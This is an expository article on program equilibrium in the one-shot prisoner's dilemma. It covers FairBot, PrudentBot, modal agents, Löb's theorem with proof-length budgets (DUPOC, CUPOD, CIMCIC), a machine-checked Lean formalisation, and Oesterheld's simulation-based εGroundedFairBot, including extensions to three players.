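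Once PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA can verify that this proof exists, so the condition in line 3 is met. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot applies the same rule to PrudentBot, which creates a Löbian circle, and both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, because line 2 requires a proof that the opponent cooperates.

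The table shows what each program earns against various opponents:

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | A copy of itself | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cooperation between PrudentBots is more sensitive to the choice of proof systems than cooperation between FairBots. Patrick LaVictoire, who announced the work of Barasz and colleagues online, gave the exact condition in a reply to a reader. Two PrudentBots cooperate only if the system each uses in line 3 can prove the consistency of the system the other uses in line 2. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore defects against one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and higher systems are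 built the same way. LaVictoire recommended keeping PA in line 2 and using something like PA+100 in line 3, which lets a PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

A reply to *Is there only one FairBot?* gives another program that the standard PrudentBot defects against. The program cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But proving that it defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, so PrudentBot defects and both programs get a payoff of 1.

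### Modal agents and how to settle a match

FairBot and PrudentBot choose their moves only by what is provable about the opponent's moves. Barasz and colleagues call programs of this kind *modal agents*, because logicians class □ as a modal operator. Write X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z". X is a modal agent if a single formula φ gives its move against every opponent Z:

X(Z) ↔ φ( Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ) )

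Here ↔ means "if and only if", Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents that X uses as test cases, and every move mentioned in φ must be inside a □. An agent with no test cases has *rank* 0, and any other agent has a higher rank than the agents it uses. With ⊥ for a contradiction and ¬ for "not", the formulas are:

- CooperateBot: always true;
- DefectBot: always false;
- FairBot: □Z(FairBot);
- PrudentBot: □Z(PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)).

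The last part of PrudentBot's formula expresses a proof in PA+1 as a proof in PA of a statement that begins "if PA is consistent". FairBot has rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it uses DefectBot as a test case. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can make different moves against two programs that provably behave alike, which a modal agent never does.

When two modal agents meet, each formula refers to the other's move. The modal fixed-point theorem guarantees that the formulas have a solution, and a companion theorem shows that there is only one. Finding it doesn't require searching for proofs, only filling in a table of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement of the form □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every such statement is true there, as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. Level 1 corresponds to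 PA being consistent but PA+1 being inconsistent, and level 2 to PA+1 being consistent as well. Every reference to a move is inside a □, so each level depends only on the levels below it. The entries eventually stop changing, and the value they settle on is the real move.

The first four rows of this table establish the outcome when PrudentBot plays FairBot. The last three show what happens if PrudentBot uses PA instead of PA+1 in line 3.

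| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| FairBot passes the check in line 3 | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
| FairBot passes the weaker check | true | false | false | false |
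| Weaker PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | false | false | false |
| FairBot cooperates with weaker PrudentBot | true | true | false | false |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0, where everything is provable. The check in line 3 passes at a given level if the statement "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" is true at every lower level. The statement is true at level 0 because PA is inconsistent there, and it is true from level 1 up because FairBot defects. FairBot therefore passes the check at every level, and FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other. The weaker check omits the condition that PA is consistent, so FairBot's cooperation at level 0 makes it fail from level 1 up. PrudentBot with the weaker check therefore defects from level 1 up, and FairBot defects from level 2 up.

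Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the paper, built a program that automatically works out the outcome of a match. According to LaVictoire, the group found PrudentBot only after it had this tool. An earlier candidate, Masquerade, did not cooperate with the original FairBot.

### Why PrudentBot needs a test case

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot cannot be simplified by removing its reference to DefectBot, because any rank 0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

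In the proof, a rank 0 agent X chooses its move by a formula φ whose only input is the opponent's move against X. Against CooperateBot, that input is "true". Against FairBot, it is □X(FairBot), because FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that X does. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves □X(FairBot), so the two inputs are provably equivalent and φ must give the same answer for both. FairBot and CooperateBot then differ only in how they treat other agents, such as DefectBot.

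One reader of the announcement thought the theorem reflected badly on FairBot. He proposed a rank 0 agent that cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation would bring about the opponent's, and cannot prove that the opponent would cooperate even if the agent defected. He argued that this agent is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and defects against CooperateBot. The theorem implies that it cannot also cooperate with FairBot.

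In his view the agent is behaving sensibly, because if FairBot's proof system were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone and the best reply would be to defect. FairBot cannot prove that its proof system is consistent, so it finds no proof that the agent cooperates, and so FairBot defects. LaVictoire replied that he still thought a good decision theory should achieve cooperation with FairBot. The theorem shows that the two aims conflict for rank 0 agents, but it does not show which one to give up.

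### No program is best against everyone

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the payoff table, but not against every possible opponent. No program does best against every possible opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else.

Barasz and colleagues hoped that a narrower kind of optimality might hold among modal agents. They found three obstacles:

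- **TrollBot** cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal opponent, there is some modal agent that cooperates with one and defects against the other.
- **JustBot** cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can defect against JustBot and get 3. But JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot against everyone, so no modal agent can treat the two differently. PrudentBot cooperates with both and gets 2.
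- **WaitFairBot** behaves like FairBot but uses a much stronger proof system, PA+K, and defects at every level up to K. A modal agent's formula can use only a limited number of levels. For any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, a large enough K makes WaitFairBot look like DefectBot at all of them, so the two never reach mutual cooperation.

Cooperating whenever the proof search finds nothing would not help. LaVictoire pointed out that this would reward opponents for making themselves impossible to analyse and then defecting.

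A reader added a fourth obstacle, UnfairBot, which cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. This is because every □ statement is true at level 0 of the table, so a modal agent makes the same move against every opponent at that level. PA can prove only what is true at every level, so it cannot prove both that the agent cooperates with FairBot and that the agent defects against UnfairBot.

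TrollBot and UnfairBot reward strange behaviour, and Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet programs like TrollBot or JustBot in practice. Another reader suggested a more natural family of opponents. The level 0 program always cooperates. Each higher-level program runs its opponent against the program one level down and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot gets 3 against the level 0 program but only 1 against every higher-level program.

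A program that defects at level 0 and cooperates at every other level gets 3 at level 0, 0 at level 1 (where the opponent copies its defection) and 2 at each level after that. If it meets one opponent at each level from 0 to 3, it earns 7 in total, while PrudentBot earns 6. LaVictoire accepted the example but said he would still defect against the whole family unless its higher levels were more common than plain CooperateBots.

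### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

The case for PrudentBot over FairBot is that PrudentBot takes advantage of a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues argue that people do this all the time without thinking of it as betrayal. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into something much worse, but it almost certainly won't, so the situation can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Yet nobody thinks they should go out and infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

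LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks that happen not to fall on anyone. Anything that does not respond to predictions of our behaviour can count as a CooperateBot, and we gain nothing by rewarding it, because the payoffs already include any concern we have for its welfare.

This argument assumes that no one else reacts to how we treat CooperateBot. *My solution, which assumes computation is expensive* proposes an enforcer that does react, by defecting against any program that defects against CooperateBot. The paper presents this as a way for like-minded programs to coordinate with little computation, since each has to make only one prediction about the other. PrudentBot gets 1 against an enforcer and 3 against CooperateBot, while FairBot gets 2 against both. If everything else is equal, exploiting CooperateBot gives a higher total score only when CooperateBots outnumber enforcers.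 We can't work out by logic whether they do, because that depends on which programs are in use.

A reader who preferred CliqueBot raised an evolutionary objection to FairBot. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots also get 2, so their numbers can grow by chance until there are enough for DefectBots to exploit. PrudentBots would keep CooperateBots from spreading, since a CooperateBot gets 0 against a PrudentBot. But FairBots get 2 among PrudentBots, so FairBots could spread first, and CooperateBots could then spread among them.

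The payoffs suggest that this takes a lot of drift, because DefectBots gain an advantage only once more than half of the FairBot population has turned into CooperateBots. If c is the share that has turned, a newly arrived DefectBot earns 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c on average, while the other programs earn 2. CliqueBots avoid this problem because they immediately defect against any changed program, even if the change is harmless.

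### What the authors do not claim

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The set-up assumes that each program receives the other's true source code, and even the versions with limited proofs might need impractically long computations. LaVictoire said he would not enter a proof-searching program in a tournament then under way, because it would run out of time before finding the proof it needed.

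They also see no direct lesson for people, whose ability to read one another is nothing like access to source code. Nor do they think it straightforward to apply the results to governments and companies, though these may be closer to the model. They present their theorems as showing that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. They leave open what happens with more than two players, with probabilities in place of proofs, and in games with several good outcomes.

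Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their results carry over to programs that search only for proofs up to a suitable length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, were less sure that existing logic is enough to build such versions of every modal agent, and listed the existence of a PrudentBot with limited proof length as an open problem.

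## Proof search with a limited budget

No program can search through proofs of every length, so a working FairBot needs a budget, k, that limits proof length, and a default move for when it finds no proof.

Critch and colleagues define several programs of this kind. Each reads the opponent's code and searches every text of up to k characters for a proof of a particular statement.

| Program | Statement it tries to prove | If it finds a proof | If it does not |
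|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | the opponent cooperates with this program | cooperate | defect |
| CUPOD | the opponent defects against this program | defect | cooperate |
| CIMCIC | if this program cooperates, so does the opponent | cooperate | defect |
| DIMCID | if this program cooperates, the opponent defects | defect | cooperate |

DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limited budget for proof search. CUPOD stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", CIMCIC for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", and DIMCID for "defect if my cooperation implies defection".

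The budget can change the outcome even against the simplest opponent. DefectBot always defects, but no proof of this fits into 10 characters, so CUPOD with k = 10 finds no proof, cooperates and gets 0. With k = 10⁹, it can search proofs up to about 200,000 pages long, which is more than enough, so it defects and gets 1.

### Why a budget seems to rule out cooperation

Suppose two DUPOCs meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof seems to need to describe another proof, which describes another, and so on forever, making it infinitely long and too long for any budget. Both searches would then fail, and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 percent predicted defection.

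Löb's theorem explains why two unlimited FairBots cooperate, but it guarantees only that a proof exists, not that it fits within a given budget. Raising the budget k may not help, because it changes the programs and therefore the statement they have to prove. If the shortest proof grew with k and always exceeded it, the search would fail at every budget.

Several people had told Andrew Critch that they expected the result to still hold when the proof search has a limited budget. In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he says he was suspicious because he had never seen a satisfactory proof. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied the lengths of similar proofs, but his results did not quite apply because these programs refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves.

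### Löb's theorem with a budget

Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, supplied the missing proof. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p[k] be a statement that mentions k, such as "DUPOC with budget k cooperates with a copy of itself". In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

**If the proof system proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for all k above some threshold, then p[k] has a proof of at most k characters for all k above some threshold.**

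The two thresholds may differ. Two DUPOCs meet the condition because, if there is a proof of at most k characters that DUPOC cooperates with its copy, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. The theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists once k is large enough, so both programs find it, cooperate and get 2.

The proof fits within the budget because a single argument of fixed length covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing k down, which takes few digits. Raising the budget from a million to a billion characters adds three digits each time the proof mentions k, so the budget eventually exceeds the length of the proof.

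The general argument avoids the infinite regress as Löb's original does, by using a sentence that refers to itself: "if this sentence has a short enough proof, the programs cooperate". The extra work is counting characters, especially when one proof has to verify another. Critch and colleagues assume that verifying a proof of length ℓ takes a proof no longer than some constant times ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a theorem about their own proof system. Their bound is much looser, a polynomial of degree 16, but it suffices because the argument only needs to verify proofs whose length grows like a power of log k, and k eventually exceeds even the sixteenth power of that length.

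The theorem does not establish how large k must be, and Critch and colleagues list calculating actual proof lengths as an open problem. Critch reports in a post that two FairBots with different budgets cooperate as long as both budgets are large and each program gets a small allowance for the size of its input. Programs can also cooperate without being certain that the other will. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, and q of at least one half, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80 percent when q is 0.9.

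Running time is a bigger obstacle, because the time needed to check every text in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter to the theorem, so a program could try the known proof of cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. But a proof prepared in advance works only against opponents written in the expected way. In 2022, Critch and colleagues left open whether two DUPOCs with a smarter search could finish on an ordinary computer, and how much the two programs' code could differ.

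### Why the friendlier default does worse

CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC. It defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits a program that cooperates, whereas DUPOC may defect against one.

Yet for large k, two CUPODs defect and each gets 1, for the same reason that two DUPOCs cooperate. A CUPOD cooperates by default only if it finds no proof that the other will defect, and here it finds one. At k = 10, no useful proof fits within the limit, so two CUPODs would cooperate and two DUPOCs would defect.

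Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to organisations. Two companies might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they then open their records to each other, a prediction of defection could become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues advise adopting DUPOC-like policies before becoming transparent. This is an analogy, since companies do not search for formal proofs and the theorem does not show that they reason the same way.

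Critch and colleagues prove that CIMCIC cooperates both with its copies and with DUPOC when k is large. CIMCIC might seem likely to get stuck for another reason, since it requires only a conditional promise and two such programs might each wait for the other. But suppose there is a proof, using at most half the budget, that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other. A few more lines turn it into a proof of the statement each program is looking for. Both extended proofs fit into the full budget, so both programs cooperate. A short proof of mutual cooperation would therefore guarantee mutual cooperation, which is the condition the bounded theorem needs.

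### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They saw a tempting argument for this, which is that the two programs are mirror images and so should make opposite moves, and DUPOC cannot be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable.

They rejected this argument because the mirror image is imperfect. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not exchange them inside the routine that checks proofs. For instance, if that routine represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a fact about one move might have a shorter proof than the matching fact about the other. One program's search could then succeed while the other's ran out of budget.

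Duclaux and colleagues (November 2026) remove the imperfection by designing a proof system that treats the two moves alike. The system adds to Peano arithmetic one symbol for each move and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout any proof gives another proof of exactly the same length.

They also had to change how proofs refer to programs. If a proof named DUPOC by an ordinary number, the exchange would leave that number alone, and the new proof would still be about DUPOC. They therefore build the names out of the two move symbols, so that the exchange turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's. The argument then works as follows:

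1. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC. CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD. Exchanging the two moves turns either statement into the other.
2. Both programs have the same budget, and the exchange preserves length. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect. But DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. So both searches fail.
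4. Each program makes its default move. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

This result holds for every k, however small, unlike the results that use Löb's theorem. But it applies to their proof system, and the 2022 objection still stands for a system that treats the two moves differently.

### Checking the proofs by machine

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalised theirs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. They chose the definitions and theorems, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of those lines establish the bound on the work needed to verify one proof inside another. Readers have to trust only the kernel, an existing library of logic and ten definitions, not the agents. The Lean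 code proves what the programs would do without running their proof searches, which would take far too long. Earlier in 2026, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* presented a smaller Lean formalisation, with nine programs and hand-written proofs.

The work also overturned one of the 2022 examples. Critch and colleagues had included an exercise on what DIMCID does against CooperateBot, and their answer was that both cooperate. DIMCID defects only if it can prove "if this program cooperates, the opponent defects", and CooperateBot never defects.

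The answer is wrong because a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore needs little more to become a proof that "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". If the first proof is short, DIMCID would find the second and defect. By the bounded theorem, this means that a short proof of its defection exists for large k. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's behaviour, so DIMCID defects against everyone. CIMCIC avoids this problem because a proof of its statement makes it cooperate, so the "if" part is true and the opponent does cooperate.

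Critch had found the right answer years earlier in a series of blog posts, where he calls a program with the same rule IndignationBot. He states in the fourth post that the version with a budget defects against CooperateBot and every other program.

### Proving that a search has failed

Two DUPOCs cooperate because their searches succeed. A program whose move depends on a search failing is much harder to predict. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent's source code is identical to CUPOD's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

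CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC at every budget, because DUPOC is not CUPOD and the proof system proves nothing false. DUPOC would cooperate too if it could prove within its budget that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search finds no proof, so DUPOC needs a proof of at most k characters that the false statement "DUPOC is CUPOD" has no proof within the same limit.

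One way to prove this is to show, one by one, that every text of up to k characters fails, but that proof is far longer than k characters. A shorter proof would have to rule out all of them at once. That is about as hard as proving that the system contains no contradiction of roughly k characters, because one can derive any false statement from a contradiction in a few more lines.

For any fixed length n, the system can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction that is up to n characters long. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least nᵋ characters for some ε above zero. Nobody knows whether about n characters are enough, and Duclaux and colleagues call this question the bounded consistency problem. If DUPOC can find the proof it needs, it cooperates with CupodTrollBot and both get 2. If not, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

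No general method can prove every failed search within that search's own budget, because some failures require longer proofs. Consider a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects, which means that "this program defects against its copy" is true but has no proof of at most k characters. The example leaves open whether the particular failure that matters to DUPOC has a short proof.

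Duclaux and colleagues' PrudentBot with a budget has the same problem. It has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and DUPOC defects there only because its own proof search fails. Without budgets, a stronger proof system can complete this check, and Oesterheld showed that PrudentBot then also cooperates with CIMCIC. When the search is limited, the only remedy is a larger budget. Whether the new PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC or even its own copy therefore depends on the open problem. If the proofs don't fit within the budget, both bots defect in all these pairings.

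Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, and 69 of the 78 possible pairings have a definite outcome. The other nine depend on proofs of this kind. For their main results, they assume that these proofs do not fit within the budget, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

### Equilibria among eight programs

Once we know how each pair of programs plays, we can ask which programs players would choose. Duclaux and colleagues studied this question for eight programs that can read each other's full code (they also study partial access). Their payoffs differ from those in the running example. A lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperators get 2 each, mutual defectors get 0 each, and a lone cooperator gets −1. A player still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation now gives each player 2 more than mutual defection, instead of 1 more.

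| Program | Rule | Its payoff against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperates | 2 |
| DefectBot | always defects | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot | 2 |
| DBot | does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | −1 |
| OBot | cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 |
| EBot | defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a mirroring test program | −1 |
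| DUPOC | cooperates if it proves that the opponent does | 2 |
| CUPOD | defects if it proves that the opponent does | −1 |

The payoffs of DBot and EBot depend on the assumption about failed searches. Both cooperate with DUPOC because DUPOC's search fails against DefectBot, and DUPOC cannot prove within its budget that the search fails.

Players may also choose a program at random. The equilibria then fall into three groups:

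- **Full cooperation.** Each player uses DUPOC, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and gets 2.
- **Partial cooperation.** Each player uses CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each averages 1.5.
- **Full defection.** Each player uses DefectBot, alone or mixed with up to one third OBot, and gets 0.

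DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. Suppose a player uses CooperateBot with probability x, TitForTatBot with probability t and DUPOC the rest of the time. A DefectBot earns 3x against this mixture, so x must be at most 2/3 to keep it from gaining an advantage. An OBot cooperates with CooperateBot but exploits TitForTatBot, so it earns 2x + 3t, which must be at most 2. Together these limits keep x + t at or below 8/9, so the probability of DUPOC must be at least 1/9.

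Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population in which a program's share grows whenever it earns more than average, to see which equilibrium the population might reach. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run, alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 of them.

These results depend on which programs are available. Removing CUPOD changed nothing important. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 percent. DupocTrollBot cooperates with everything except DUPOC, so DefectBot gets 3 from playing against it, while DUPOC gets nothing. When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and a related program, every population reached full cooperation again. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about failed searches, 95.9 percent of populations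 reached full cooperation.

These simulations did not include PrudentBot, and adding it could change the results. In the equilibrium where players use CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DUPOC one third, the effect depends on whether proofs of failed searches fit into the budget. If they do, PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with DUPOC, for an average payoff of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 2.67, so players would switch to it. If they don't, PrudentBot averages exactly 2, and players gain nothing by switching.

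The simulations also deduct nothing from an agent's payoff for computation. Once everyone cooperates, CooperateBot gets the same payoff of 2 as DUPOC without searching for proofs, so even a small deduction would favour CooperateBot.

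## Cooperation by simulating the other program

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it. A player who wants to reward cooperation could submit a program that simulates how the opponent's program would play against it, then makes the same move. This works against simple opponents such as CooperateBot, with which the program cooperates, and DefectBot, against which it defects. It also works when only one player's program simulates the other.

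If both players submit it, the programs start an endless chain of copies of each other, and neither ever makes a move.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a program that sometimes cooperates without looking. He calls it εGroundedFairBot:

```
1  with probability ε:
2      cooperate
3  otherwise:
4      run the opponent's program against this program
5      make the same move
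```

When two of these programs meet, each copy in the chain stops it with probability ε. The chance that the chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The copy that stops the chain cooperates, and each copy above it then makes the same move. Both players therefore always cooperate and each get a payoff of 2.

Computing one player's move takes 1/ε program runs on average. At ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs, one of the player's own program and 19 simulations. Computing the other player's move takes a separate chain of runs with the same average length.

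Suppose Row switches to a program that cooperates with probability x against εGroundedFairBot. Column's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so Row's expected payoff is

1 − x + 2[ε + (1 − ε)x] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

Row's program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real match, so it cannot cooperate only when Column is simulating it. If ε is below 1/2, Row does best by always cooperating (x = 1), which earns 2, while always defecting earns 1 + 2ε. Two εGroundedFairBots therefore form a program equilibrium when ε is at most 1/2.

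A smaller ε gives less away to defectors but takes longer:

| ε | Average runs per move | DefectBot's payoff | εGroundedFairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Unlike FairBot, then, εGroundedFairBot is not quite unexploitable, because it cooperates with a defector with probability ε.

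### A repeated game inside a single move

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat in a repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, since it cooperates without knowing anything about the opponent. Each copy above it responds to the previous round, and the real move corresponds to the last round.

The repeated game and the chain of simulations also match numerically. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continues with probability p after each round, cooperation is worthwhile when p is at least 1/2. The chain of simulations continues with probability 1 − ε, so the equivalent condition is that ε is at most 1/2. A constant defector would earn an expected total of 3 + p/(1 − p) in the repeated game. Multiplying this by 1 − p and replacing p with 1 − ε gives 3ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε, which is the defector's expected payoff against the simulating program.

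Oesterheld extends the idea to other two-player games with a family of programs called εGroundedπBots. The programmer chooses an opening move and a rule, π, for responding to the opponent's last move. These define a strategy for the repeated game, and the program inherits properties of that strategy. For example, if an opponent can gain only a little at the strategy's expense, the same is true of the program.

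But each program has access to only one earlier move by its opponent. This rules out grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, because it depends on the whole history. It also rules out win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, because it depends on both players' last moves.

The short memory limits which agreements the players can sustain. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 has $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles. Player 2 then returns either $2 or $4. Suppose they agree that player 1 always sends the money and player 2 returns each amount about half the time. Oesterheld's programs cannot sustain this agreement, because a single $2 return looks the same whether player 2 is following the agreement or always returning $2. Programs that look back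 over many rounds can sustain it by having player 2 alternate between the amounts in a fixed pattern, so that any departure is visible.

### Simulation compared with proof

Running a program requires much less understanding than proving something about it. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, but a program that holds a copy of the network can still run it. Simulation also depends only on the other program's behaviour, so an extra space in its code or a different programming language doesn't change the result.

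The amount of computation depends on what the programs do. Twenty runs of a short script take almost no time, but twenty runs of a large model that deliberates at length could take a lot. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld agreed that there was something wasteful about the repeated simulation, since a proof of cooperation does not get longer as ε shrinks. He suggested that a clever compiler could recognise two εGroundedFairBots and work out the result without running the whole chain. A general proof search, however, can take exponentially long.

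Proof search with a budget has the advantage that it always finishes. If the opponent's program runs forever, so does a simulation of it.

Simulation is also a poor way to find out whether an opponent cooperates unconditionally. Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could have got 3. To avoid this, εGroundedFairBot would need to know what the opponent would do if εGroundedFairBot defected. It can simulate the opponent against a version of itself that defects, but the opponent may treat that version differently because it is a different program. Oesterheld told Filan that a program could start by checking for opponents that never read their input. He thought this would help in a tournament but found it unsatisfying as a general solution.

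He also questioned whether exploiting CooperateBot is always wise. Its author may have chosen it at random from the hierarchy in which CooperateBot is level 0 and each higher level copies what the opponent does against the level below. Suppose the author picks level 0 with probability ε, level 1 with probability ε(1 − ε), and so on. A program that defects only against level 0 gets nothing against level 1, so it averages 3ε + 2(1 − ε)², which is 1.955 at ε = 0.05, compared with 2 for cooperating with every level.

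### Do different designs cooperate with one another?

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC and a modified PrudentBot, and that these three also cooperate with one another. Any two of the four form an equilibrium. CliqueBot is incompatible with all of them. The proof for DUPOC and εGroundedFairBot is short:

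1. If there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DUPOC, DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does εGroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.
3. So if there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC does not even need Löb's theorem. It looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and step 2 provides one.

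PrudentBot needs a modification because it checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and εGroundedFairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's version relaxes this check, so that the opponent passes if it defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.05, both programs cooperate when θ is at most 0.95. The original PrudentBot would defect and get an expected payoff of 1.10, while εGroundedFairBot would get 0.95.

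These proofs set aside limits on proof length, so they do not settle how a PrudentBot with a limited budget would fare.

### Why three players are harder

Extending this approach to three players by simulating both opponents, and cooperating only if both do, makes the expected number of simulations grow without limit when ε is small. At ε = 0.05, each program starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε = 0.95, or 1.9 on average. Those start 3.61 on average, and so on.

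Let h be the probability that a program halts. The program either stops at once, with probability ε, or starts two simulations that must both halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one half, h = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05, the program halts about 5 percent of the time and runs forever the other 95 percent. Raising ε above one half would fix this, but each program would then ignore its opponents most of the time.

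Each program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player dilemma in which each player either gives 1 to everyone, including itself, or keeps 2. A player who sees a defection can respond by defecting, which hurts the original defector, whoever that was. Cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

It fails when the punishment has to target the right player. In another example from Cooper and colleagues:

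- Players 2 and 3 each choose between cooperating, which gives 3 to all three players, and defecting, which gives 8 to the defector alone.
- Player 1 can leave the payoffs alone, or take 3 from player 2 or player 3 and give it to the other.

If everyone cooperates and player 1 leaves the payoffs unchanged, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects, it gets 11, a gain of 5. Player 3 can defect in return, which reduces player 2's payoff by only 3, and a fine from player 1 reduces it by another 3. The two punishments together outweigh the gain, but neither does alone.

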